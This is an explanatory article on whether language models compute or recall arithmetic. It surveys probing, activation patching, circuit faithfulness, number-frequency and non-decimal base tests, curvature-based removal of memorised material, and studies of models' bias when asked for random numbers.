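# Do language models compute arithmetic or recall it? Evidence from probes and circuit studies

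## What would count as computing a sum, and how researchers look inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. They don't program the rules of arithmetic into it, but a model given "36+59=" will usually continue with 95, and it can do this in one step, without written working. How the network does this is an open question. The answer has some practical importance, because a model that has memorised sums will fail on sums that weren't in its training data, while a model that follows a procedure should handle them.

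A correct answer does not show how it was reached. One pupil may know by heart that 36 and 59 make 95. Another may reason that the total is in the nineties and that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. A third may add in columns and carry the 1. A teacher can try to tell them apart by setting harder sums and looking at their mistakes, or by asking to see their working. Researchers do both with language models, where the working consists of long lists of numbers inside the network.

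### Four ways to reach 95

The simplest possibility is *stored answers*. The training text contained "36+59=95", perhaps many times, and training left a link between question and answer in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The model then completes "36+59=" the same way it completes "The capital of France is".

A model could also combine *partial rules*, which researchers call heuristics. A heuristic raises the probability of a set of answers when the two numbers fit a pattern. For example, one rule might favour results from 90 to 99 when the first number is in the thirties and the second is close to 60. Another might favour results that end in 5 when the last digits are 6 and 9. Neither rule alone determines the sum, but 95 is the only number that satisfies both.

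*A general procedure within a limited range* handles every pair of numbers the same way but works only up to some limit, such as 999. One candidate is the Clock algorithm, which turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. *A general procedure for numbers of any length* has no such limit. An example is the column addition taught in schools, which uses the same steps for two columns or two hundred.

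These accounts lead to different expectations about a model's behaviour:

| Account | Sums absent from training | Rare numbers | Typical errors | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Fails, apart from lucky guesses | Accuracy follows how often the sum appears in the training text | No arithmetic pattern; perhaps the answer to a more common sum | Fails as soon as the stored sums run out |
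| Partial rules | Mostly right where enough rules apply | Somewhat worse, since training offered fewer examples to shape the rules | Near misses, such as the right last digit with the wrong tens | Gets worse as numbers leave the ranges that the rules cover |
| General procedure, limited range | As good as on familiar sums | Little effect | Few, and spread evenly over the range | Sharp failure at the boundary |
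| General procedure, any length | As good as on familiar sums | Little effect | Occasional slips, such as a dropped carry | Keeps working, with a few more slips per extra column |

In practice, recall and computation can produce similar results. A model may add common numbers more accurately than rare ones because it recalls sums, but the same pattern could come from a general procedure if training gave the model only an imprecise representation of rare numbers such as 887. Near misses are ambiguous too, because a procedure with imprecise inputs will also produce answers close to the correct one. A single model may also store the answer to 2+2 but work out 226+68 in some other way.

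The accounts overlap. Column addition relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, and a collection of rules that each fit a single pair of numbers is effectively a lookup table. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, urge caution with the word "algorithm" for a related reason. They discuss a small network that learned modular addition, in which totals wrap round at a fixed number (the modulus) as hours do on a clock face. The network closely approximates a set of trigonometric equations, but it uses numbers fixed in its weights, so it cannot switch to a different modulus as a program implementing the equations could. The definition of a procedure therefore needs to include the range of problems it can handle.

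### How much a model could store

Stored answers cannot fully explain how language models add, because there are too many possible sums. The 100 whole numbers below 100 form 10,000 ordered pairs, and the numbers below 1,000 form a million. The 9 billion ten-digit numbers form about 8 × 10^19 pairs, more than any training corpus could hold. Even a corpus of a hundred trillion tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) containing only ten-digit sums would cover fewer than one pair in a million. Treating 36+59 and 59+36 as the same sum only halves the totals. Maltoni and Ferrara apply this reasoning to OpenAI's GPT-4, whose success with long numbers rules out exhaustive memorisation.

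The argument is no longer convincing for small numbers, as an experiment in the same paper illustrates. Maltoni and Ferrara trained a network with only 701,000 parameters (adjustable weights) to add binary numbers from 0 to 127. They trained it on 12,288 of the 16,384 possible pairs and held back the other 4,096. The network learned to add in fewer than 50 passes through the training set and did about as well on the pairs it had never seen, so it had learned more than a list of answers. The researchers then replaced the correct answers with random ones, so that there was nothing to compute. After 1,000 passes the network reproduced 87.8% of the training answers, but its accuracy on the held-back pairs never rose.

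Storage took more than twenty times as many passes, which suggests that training will tend to find a regularity where one exists. But the tiny network stored well over 10,000 arbitrary answers, more than the whole addition table for numbers below 100. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta that many arithmetic studies use, has about 8 billion parameters, more than ten thousand times as many as the tiny network. It therefore has room to memorise every two-digit sum, so success on such sums is weak evidence of computation. Much of the detailed work on models' internals uses numbers below 1,000, where counting the possible sums is not enough to tell whether a model computes or recalls them, and researchers have to look inside.

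### From "226-68=" to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in a stack of layers. Later studies of transformers' internals commonly use the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The prompt "226-68=", which Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) trace through Llama 3 8B in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, helps illustrate that description.

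The model first splits the text into tokens. In Llama 3 every whole number from 0 to 999 is one token, so the prompt's four tokens are 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. For each token the model looks up a vector called an embedding, which is a list of several thousand numbers learned during training. At this point the vector at the equals sign contains no information about 226 or 68.

Each token position keeps a vector throughout the network, and every layer adds its output to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. If *x*₀ is the embedding, and *a*ₖ and *m*ₖ are the outputs of the two parts of layer *k*, then the vector after *L* layers is

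*x*_L = *x*₀ + (*a*₁ + *m*₁) + (*a*₂ + *m*₂) + … + (*a*_L + *m*_L)

The formula leaves out a rescaling step between layers, which researchers usually fold into the neighbouring weights. Because the total is a plain sum, they can ask how much each part contributed.

The first part of a layer, *a*ₖ, comes from attention heads, the only components that copy information from one token position to another. At each position, a head gives a weight to every position up to and including that one, takes a weighted average of what it reads there, and adds the result to the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the last position, the equals sign, so heads must bring the two numbers and the minus sign there before the model can subtract.

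The second part, *m*ₖ, comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which has thousands of neurons and works on one position at a time. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, which is large when the residual stream fits some pattern. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that activation, to the stream. This vector can favour certain answers, so a neuron could in principle implement a rule like "if the result lies between 150 and 180, raise the scores of those numbers".

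After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the equals sign into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. If 158 has the highest probability, the model has the sum right. One complete run like this is called a forward pass. Llama 3 can write 158 in a single pass. Google's Gemma 2 splits numbers into digits, so it needs three passes and has to produce the 1 before the 5 and the 8. Results from one kind of model may not hold for the other, a limit that Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge for their own work.

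Researchers found that in Llama 3 8B, the MLP in the first layer processes the numbers and the operator at their own positions. A few attention heads each copy information from one of those positions to the equals sign, where the MLPs in the middle and late layers raise the score of the correct answer.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, describe a similar route in GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model with 20 billion parameters. Using sums of numbers up to 520, they applied the model's final scoring step to the unfinished vector after each layer, a method known as early decoding or the logit lens. In the set with larger numbers, the correct answer became a serious candidate only around layers 35 to 40 of 44 and ranked first only in the last layer. When both numbers and their sum were below 100, the answer emerged as early as layer 26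 and ranked first from around layers 32 to 34 onward. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that easy sums may involve a different mechanism. The earlier emergence would fit a model that stores small sums, but it would equally fit a single mechanism that reaches a confident result sooner when the numbers are small and familiar.

### What a probe can establish

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a quantity from a language model's internal vectors. They run many prompts through the model, save the vectors from a chosen layer and position, and train the probe to predict, say, the last digit of the sum, without changing the model itself. They then test the probe on prompts not used in training.

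Nikankin and colleagues trained probes at each layer and position of Llama 3 8B to pick the correct answer out of 1,000 possible ones. The probes succeeded only at the final position, and only from about layer 16 of 32 onwards. Because the answer becomes readable there, the later MLPs are the obvious place to search for the mechanism.

A probe has weights of its own, so it may memorise its training examples instead of detecting information in the model's vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a check called a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels. The probe can predict these labels only by memorising them. If it scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, the 95% is very weak evidence about the model. Researchers can also compare the result with that of a probe on a network with random weights, since even that network's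 vectors carry a good deal of information about the input.

The deeper problem is that a probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The vector for 226 may well indicate that the number is even, whether or not any later layer uses that information. Belinkov discusses experiments in which researchers erased a property that probes could read easily, and the language model did not necessarily get much worse at its task.

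In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which has further training to follow requests. They gave it 800 three-digit sums, chosen so that it got about half of them wrong. In the last layers, probes could read the first digit of the true sum with over 90% accuracy, so they must have found the right digit in roughly four fifths of the failures or more. The model therefore often had information about the correct answer when it wrote a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap on a task where a model has to choose among about 50 candidate values. When the model chose wrongly, a probe still recovered the right value 73.9% of the time.

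Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes in the Gemma experiment did the addition themselves, since the model's layers also hold the operands (the numbers to be added). At layer 5, probes could read the digits of both operands with 88% to 100% accuracy, but they could not reliably read the first digit of the sum until much later layers. Access to the operands was evidently not enough for the probes to work out the sum. The researchers' modest interpretation is that the late layers hold partial, noisy information about the result, which the probe learns to clean up.

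A failed probe proves even less than a successful one. In the same experiment, a linear probe that read the digit as a position along a straight line recovered almost nothing, but a probe that read it as an angle on a circle did about as well as a small neural network. A researcher who had tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the model contained no information about the answer.

### Changing the model's internals

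To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change something and watch the output. The most common method is activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026) describes as taking two prompts and three forward passes. A researcher might run "21+17=" and save the output of every component, then run "226-68=" to see the normal result. In the third pass, the researcher runs "226-68=" again but replaces one component's output with the value saved from "21+17=". If 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely, that component carried information the answer depends on.

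Nikankin and colleagues found their arithmetic components in this way, using prompts whose numbers and results lay between 0 and 1,000. They scored each patch as follows, where P is a probability before the patch and P* the probability after it:

*E* = ½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

Suppose a patch raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowers that of 158 from 0.9 to 0.3. The first term is 4, the second is 2, and *E* is 3. Because the terms are relative changes, a rise from a very small probability can dominate the score. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which covers models of up to 6 billion parameters, found that the choice of measure and how the prompt is corrupted could change what researchers conclude about a model.

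The second prompt also determines what a patch can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the method traces only the difference between the two prompts. Replacing "226-68=" with "226-93=" reveals the parts of the model that handle the second number, while replacing it with "226+68=" reveals the parts that handle the operator. Neither change reveals a component that only detects that the prompt is arithmetic, because it behaves the same in every case. Baeumel and colleagues made such narrow changes in GPT-NeoX-20B. When they inserted the layer 14 attention output from a subtraction into the matching addition, the probability of the correct sum fell by more than 30%.

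The result of patching can also depend on which run receives the patch. Inserting values from a wrong run into a correct one tests whether a component is necessary for the right answer. Inserting values from a correct run into a wrong one tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Suppose one head delivers 226 to the last position, a second head delivers 68, and the MLPs need both. Damaging either head spoils the answer, so both look important. But if both numbers are wrong to begin with, repairing one head doesn't restore the answer, so that head looks irrelevant. If instead two heads deliver the same number and either is enough, damaging one has no effect, but repairing one restores the answer.

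Ablation is a less precise method, in which researchers set a component's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and see what the model can no longer do. Setting the output to zero removes all the information the component carries, including information unrelated to the particular sum, and can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Using an average over arithmetic prompts disrupts the model less, because it keeps whatever those prompts have in common.

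A component may contribute to the model's answer even if ablating it changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that become active when others fail, and they cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. Ablation findings also apply only to the prompts tested, so a component that matters for sums below 1,000 may play no part in larger ones.

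### Circuits and faithfulness

Once researchers know which components matter for a task, they can assemble them into a circuit, the subset of the model that accounts for its behaviour on that task. They then measure the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that the circuit reproduces when they ablate everything else. Nikankin and colleagues define it as

*F* = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing))

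Here NL is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token. "Nothing" means that every component is set to its average value. A circuit that does no better than this gets 0, and one that matches the whole model gets 1.

Their circuit for Llama 3 8B reached 0.96, averaged over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. That is very high for the field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internals, puts the typical figure at 60% to 80% of the variance in behaviour. However, the researchers used only prompts that the model answers correctly, so the 0.96 does not cover the model's mistakes. It is also based on comparing scores rather than counting right answers, so the circuit could still do well if the correct number came a close second on some prompts.

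High faithfulness also doesn't identify the method a circuit uses. If attention heads gather the numbers and late MLPs make the right answer more likely, the MLPs could be a lookup table of stored answers. But the circuit could also consist of neurons that each apply a partial rule, or carry out a general procedure that works up to 999. A hypothesis can distinguish these possibilities only if it names a quantity inside the model and predicts which wrong answer changing it would produce. For example, if a model works out the last digit of 36+59 separately from the sum's rough size, then patching in the last digit from a sum that ends in 7 should change the answer from 95 to 97, provided that the patch acts before the model has determined its answer. If the model retrieves 95 as one stored item, there is no reason to expect 97.

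## Evidence for recall: number frequency and the removal of memorised text

One way to look for stored answers needs no access to a model's internals. If a model recalls sums from its training text, it should do best on the numbers that appear there most often. The argument for recall has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models are more accurate on numbers that are common in their training text.
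2. A general procedure would work equally well on common and rare numbers.
3. So the models recall answers instead of computing them.

Early tests supported the first premise, but the second is doubtful. The premises also don't establish the conclusion, because a model that combines partial rules would do better on common numbers too.

### Counting numbers in the training text

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested the first premise on GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and two smaller models, all from EleutherAI. EleutherAI had also published the training data, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text called the Pile, so the researchers could count how often each whole number of up to six digits appears in it. They also counted how often two numbers appear within five words of each other, such as 23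 and 18, or 23 and 414, the product of 23 and 18.

The researchers gave the models 11 tasks. Two were plain addition and multiplication, with a first number below 100 and a second number from 1 to 50. Two more replaced the operator with "#", so the models had to infer the operation from solved examples in the prompt. The other seven were conversions between units of time, such as hours to minutes. For each task, they ranked the problems by the frequency of their numbers and compared accuracy on the top tenth with accuracy on the bottom tenth.

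With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 88.2% of the additions right, and its accuracy was 16.8 percentage points higher for the most common first numbers than for the least common. It got only 35.9% of the multiplications right, and the gap was 77.6 points. Its accuracy was more than 20 points higher when multiplying 24 than when multiplying 23. Even the "rare" numbers in this comparison appear millions of times in the Pile.

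The gaps widened to 21.9 points for addition and 89.9 for multiplication when the researchers ranked problems by how often the first number appears near the correct answer. Recall would produce this pattern, since a stored product links a question to its answer. But common numbers appear near most other numbers more often than rare ones do, so the two rankings overlap and the few extra points are weak evidence for recall.

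The gap between common and rare numbers disappeared on one task, converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. Given eight solved examples, GPT-J did this correctly 99.6% of the time. The rule was apparently simple enough that the model learned to apply it to any number.

Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes the difference in accuracy. Common numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easy by any method. Comparing 24 with 23 removes the difference in size, but 24 is still even and has more small factors. The test also has only about 100 first numbers, so each tenth in the comparison contains about ten.

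Newer models leave much less room for such a gap in addition accuracy. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, tested several open models on sums of two numbers below 500, without giving them solved examples. Llama 3 8B got 0.24% of the sums wrong. Even if every error involved a first number from the rarest tenth, accuracy on that tenth would be 97.6%. The model could have achieved this by storing more answers rather than computing them, but the first premise now has little bearing on small sums.

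### Why a real procedure could also fail on rare numbers

The second premise fails if a model represents rare numbers less precisely, because even a correct procedure would then work from inaccurate inputs. The imprecision is probably in the embeddings. Training adjusts a number's embedding using the texts that contain the number, so the embeddings of rare numbers get fewer corrections.

Kadlčík and colleagues looked for this kind of fault by training a probe to read each number's value from its embedding. The probe misread at least one of the numbers in 21% of the wrong sums from OLMo-2 7B, whose training data is public, and in 8% of those from Llama 3 8B. Most errors therefore had some other cause, or came from a fault that the probe could not detect.

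The results for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, are more informative. The probe misread only four of its numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Of these, only 4 could appear in the addition test, which used numbers from 1 to 499. The number 4 appears in about 0.4% of the possible pairs but accounted for 4.6% of the model's errors. The researchers then adjusted the four embeddings to fit the pattern of the other numbers, without changing the rest of the model. On additions involving the four numbers, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

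Better inputs thus produced better sums through the same mechanism, which the second premise overlooks. The experiment was small, though, and did not measure frequency. Its poorly represented numbers included 0 and 4, which are among the most common in text, so poor representation does not necessarily mean a number is rare.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes a similar experiment on results instead of inputs. When a model was giving a wrong answer, researchers pushed its internal vector towards the pattern for the correct number. Depending on the layer, this fixed up to 30% of errors in multiplication and up to 42% in division. The researchers supplied the correct answer, so the model need not have worked it out, but the result suggests that imprecise number vectors limit accuracy at more than one stage.

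A frequency effect is therefore compatible with both recall and computation. A more informative test would keep the numbers the same and change the rule for adding them.

### Addition in base 9

In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 36+27 is 64, not 63, because 6 plus 7 makes one nine and four units. A model that adds 36 and 27 perfectly in base 10 recognises both numerals, so if it fails in base 9, the reason cannot be that the numerals are rare or badly represented.

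Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave this test to four models of the time, using 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. The strongest was the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored as follows:

| GPT-4's accuracy (%) | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a request for written steps | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
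| With written steps | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| With written steps, after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

The other three models got less than 7% of the base-9 sums right when the prompt didn't ask for steps. To check that the models had understood the instructions, the researchers asked them which number comes after a given one in each base. GPT-4 answered 90% of these questions correctly in base 9, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of its failure.

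GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. Familiarity with a base mattered more than its similarity to ordinary arithmetic. This is another frequency effect, but it concerns the rule rather than the individual numbers.

The test is evidence against a procedure that works in any base, at least when the model has to answer without worked examples. The model could still have a reliable method for base 10 that doesn't work in base 9, just as the small network could add only with one fixed modulus.

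The worked examples also make pure recall less plausible. Sixteen of them raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%, though sixteen sums are too few to provide a table of the thousands of possible ones. The model must have been able to apply much of the method once the prompt demonstrated it. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. They add that base 9 may be a little harder, since its sums have more digits on average.

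A later study, *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025), examined the internals of Gemma 2 9B during a similar task. Each prompt contained 32 solved sums in base 8, followed by a new one. When no column carries, the answer looks the same in base 8 and base 10, and the model was right in 93 of 100 cases. When the last column carried, it usually gave the base-10 answer. For 25+16, the base-10 answer is 41 and the correct base-8 answer is 43. The model gave the base-10 answer in 68 of 100 cases where both digits needed changing, and in 83 of 100 where only the last digit did.

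When the researchers then replaced the outputs of six attention heads with those from an ordinary base-10 prompt, the model gave the base-10 answer every time. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model's early layers add in base 10 and that later heads apply a correction, which is often missing when a carry requires it. If so, poor results in base 8 mostly reflect a faulty correction and provide little evidence about whether the model recalled or computed the base-10 sum.

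Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, do better, but unfamiliar bases are still harder for them. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 120 billion parameters, on numbers of up to ten digits, giving each model 32 attempts at every problem. All eight solved every base-10 addition at least once. In base 7, the smallest model got only 8% of three-digit additions right on its first attempt but solved 98% within 32. Base-7 multiplication was much harder, and on average 40% of problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts.

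The models' written working shows more than one kind of error. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) includes two sample answers to 66+50 in base 7. In one, the model fell back on the base-10 sum, 116. In the other, it converted the numbers to 48 and 35, added them to get 83, and converted this back to the correct answer, 146. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) contains a failed base-5 addition by DeepSeek-V3 that looks more like a slip in a procedure. For 411+421200, the model wrote 422211 instead of 422111, and the wrong digit is in the one column that produces a carry. Ignoring the base would have given 421611.

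### Sorting a model's weights by curvature

All this evidence comes from varying the question. Another approach is to remove what a model has memorised and test whether it can still do arithmetic. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, did this with OLMo-2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025).

Their method relies on the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Each possible combination of changes to the model's weights is a direction in the space of weights. After training, the loss curves sharply upward in some directions, so a small change raises it steeply, and is nearly flat in others, where a small change hardly affects it.

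The researchers ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. At each MLP weight matrix *W* they recorded the incoming vectors *a*, along with the gradients *g*, which indicate how the loss would respond to a change in the matrix's output. They then averaged over all the text to obtain two tables of correlations:

*A* = average of *aa*ᵀ,  *G* = average of *gg*ᵀ

The eigenvectors of *A*, written *v*ⱼ, are the main patterns in what the matrix receives. Those of *G*, written *u*ᵢ, are the main patterns in how its output affects the loss. Pairing them splits the matrix into simple components:

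*W* = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ, where *C*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢᵀ*Wv*ⱼ

The curvature along a component is roughly λᵢμⱼ, where λᵢ and μⱼ are the eigenvalues for *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ. It is high when the component's input pattern is strong across the text and its output matters for many predictions. This approximation, called K-FAC, avoids calculating the curvature for every pair of weights, which would be impossible in a model of this size.

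The directions that memorised passages depend on look flat when curvature is averaged over many texts, because each passage depends on a different one. Suppose the average covers 1,000 texts. A direction that all of them use, with a curvature of 1 in each, has an average curvature of 1. A direction that only one memorised passage uses, with a curvature of 100, averages 0.1. That direction is still sharp for its own passage, which fits earlier research linking memorisation with sharp directions. Disturbing the particular weights that a passage depends on ruins the model's recall of it.

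The model's activity fitted this expectation. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the flattest half of the components responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to non-memorised text, whereas the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to non-memorised text.

### What the model loses

For the main experiment, the researchers kept the most curved components until these accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They did this in layers 23, 24 and 25 of 32, to two of the three MLP matrices in each. They then compared the edited model with the original:

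| Task | Performance retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt ("open book") | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source ("closed book") | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The original model could complete nearly all of a set of memorised passages word for word. The edited model completed 3.4% of them, and 16.1% of a separate set of historical quotations. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. On a test of multi-step arithmetic it fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, a larger drop than the range in the table. But accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2% on a test of judging whether expressions such as "not True and False" are true.

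Something in the flat components matters specifically to arithmetic, since neither general damage to the model nor the loss of memorised passages explains the drop. The edit did make the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and arithmetic could suffer most from such damage because it leaves no room for small errors. But the researchers also tried BalancedSubnet, an existing method that trains a model to forget a given list of passages. It harmed the prediction of ordinary text slightly more than the edit did and cut recitation of similar passages to 6%, while accuracy on GSM8K fell only to 61.0%.

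In one GSM8K problem, the edited model got only the final addition wrong. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models wrote identical working, finding 80 sheep in Charleston (4 × 20) and 160 in Toulouse (2 × 80). Both then wrote out the final sum, 20 + 80 + 160. The original model correctly gave 260, but the edited one gave 220. Merullo and colleagues point out that not every pair of answers was this similar.

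### Two readings of the same loss

The researchers offer two explanations. A model of this size may have memorised the arithmetic problems themselves, so deleting memorised material deletes them too. Alternatively, arithmetic may need precise mechanisms that the model uses for little else and that lie in the flat directions.

The experiment cannot distinguish recall from computation, because average curvature reflects how widely a model uses a component, not what the component does. Few tokens in most text complete a sum. A table of stored sums would look flat, since each entry matters for only one sum. An accurate procedure for addition could also look flat, since it matters only when there is something to add. In either case, deleting the flat components would make the model get sums wrong.

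The results for factual questions show that the edit separates common uses from rare ones more clearly than it separates recall from computation. Accuracy hardly changed for the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for rare ones, such as a company's chief executive. The model has to recall both kinds when the prompt doesn't supply them.

The researchers argue that arithmetic relies on specialised directions "regardless of whether those individual datapoints are memorized", and they say such directions could instead contain "precise and sophisticated structure". Some press coverage took the experiment as proof that language models memorise arithmetic, but the researchers don't claim this.

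Measuring curvature on text that contains only sums might help to separate the two interpretations. A procedure used for every sum would then affect every example, so its components should move towards the top of the ranking. Stored sums would stay near the bottom, because each would still have its own direction. Partial rules should fall in between, since each helps with many sums but not all.

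## What models answer when asked for a random number

A request for a random number between 1 and 10 has ten acceptable answers, and the prompt gives no reason to prefer any of them. If a model keeps answering 7, that preference comes from its training. Such requests therefore show which numbers a model favours when there is nothing to compute. They also test the popular idea that models simply repeat the numbers they have seen most often.

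### Six models and 75,600 requests

A perfectly random choice between 1 and *N* gives every number a probability of 1/*N*. Total variation distance measures how far a model is from this uniform choice:

*TV* = ½ × Σ |*P*(*n*) − 1/*N*|

Here *P*(*n*) is the probability that the model answers *n*, and the sum runs over *n* from 1 to *N*. Suppose a model asked for a number between 1 and 10 answers 7 in 80% of cases and divides the other 20% evenly among the remaining nine numbers. The probability of 7 is 0.7 above its uniform value of 0.1, and the combined probability of the other nine is 0.7 below their uniform total of 0.9. These differences add up to 1.4, and the distance is half of that, 0.7. This is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the choice uniform. A uniform choice scores 0, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 1 − 1/*N*, or 0.9 when *N* is 10.

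Some real models come close to the example. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six models for a random number from 1 to 5, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, in seven languages and at six temperatures (temperature sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before the software picks a token). Each combination had 100 calls, for a total of 75,600. Between 1 and 10, the models overwhelmingly preferred 7, and GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 and Phi-4 chose it about 80% of the time. Between 1 and 100, the most common answers were 37, 47 and 73, and most models never went below 20 or above 90.

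The models' preferences varied with the language of the request. At the highest temperature, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 every time in English but only 34% of the time in Japanese. Llama 3.1 8B preferred 8 in Chinese and Russian. This variation suggests that the models don't just favour certain numbers regardless of language.

One of the six, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reasoning included rolling dice, using the digits of π and adding up the current date, and it sometimes went through about 40 candidates for a single request. The model's final answer often differed from the number chosen at the end of that reasoning. Its answers varied somewhat more than those of most other models but were still far from uniform.

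### Base and tuned models compared

A hundred calls are too few to measure the probabilities of 100 numbers. Samples also combine the model's own preferences with the effects of the software that picks tokens. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, avoided both problems by calculating the probability of every possible answer:

*P*(*n*) = Σ *P*(spelling of *n* | prompt) × *P*(stop | prompt, spelling)

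The sum covers two spellings of each number, with and without a space in front, because models treat these as different tokens. The last factor is the probability that the model stops after writing the number. Without it, a model that writes numbers digit by digit would be counted as answering 1 whenever it began to write 17. Ansari then rescaled the results so that the probabilities of the valid answers add to 1. As a check, Ansari drew 5,000 answers from one small model. The calculated probability of its most common answer, 15, was 0.579, and its share of the sample was 0.587.

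The study covers open models with up to 8 billion parameters. In 15 cases, Ansari could compare a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with its instruction-tuned version. All 15 became less uniform after tuning. These are six of the pairs, choosing between 1 and 30:

| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Top answer, base | Top answer, tuned | Probability of 17, base | Probability of 17, tuned |
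|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

For this comparison, Ansari started each tuned model's reply with "Answer: " so that the number would come next. Tuned Gemma 3 4B put nearly all its probability on 17. Its distance from uniform was 0.966, almost the largest possible with 30 numbers. At the other extreme, the base version of OLMo-2 7B was nearly uniform. Its top answer, 19, had a probability of 4.5%, compared with 3.3% for a perfectly random choice. Some base models were much less even, with distances of up to 0.498.

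The top answer after tuning varies between models. Tuning raised the probability of 17 in ten pairs and lowered it in five. When the range was 1 to 10, the tuned models' top answer was 7 in 28 of 33 tests (Ansari tested most models both with and without the fixed opening). When the range was 1 to 100, the most common top answer was 42, but in only 13 of 33 tests.

The tuned models are more alike in the numbers they avoid. With the ends of each range excluded, base models chose multiples of 10 at 0.92 to 1.12 times the rate expected from uniform choice, while tuned models chose them at 0.00 to 0.12 times that rate. This result is most reliable for the range up to 100, because the shorter ranges contain only one or two such numbers. Both groups avoided the first and last numbers of a range. Base models chose them at 0.30 to 0.60 times the average rate, and tuned models almost never did.

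One weakness of the comparison is that base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Ansari gave them a different prompt. It contained two earlier requests with the answers 4 and 9, which may have encouraged variety. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, removed this difference by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the model's weights:

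weights = base + α × (tuned − base)

The researchers scaled the change in weights from tuning by a factor α, so that α = 0 gives the base model and α = 1 gives the released, tuned model. They used five tasks, including picking a number from 1 to 5 and tossing a coin, and measured how far the model's probabilities were from those each task called for. For Qwen2.5, the average distance rose from 0.198 at α = 0 to 0.459 at α = 1 and 0.519 at α = 1.25. The change in weights is therefore enough to make a model less random, regardless of what the prompt format adds.

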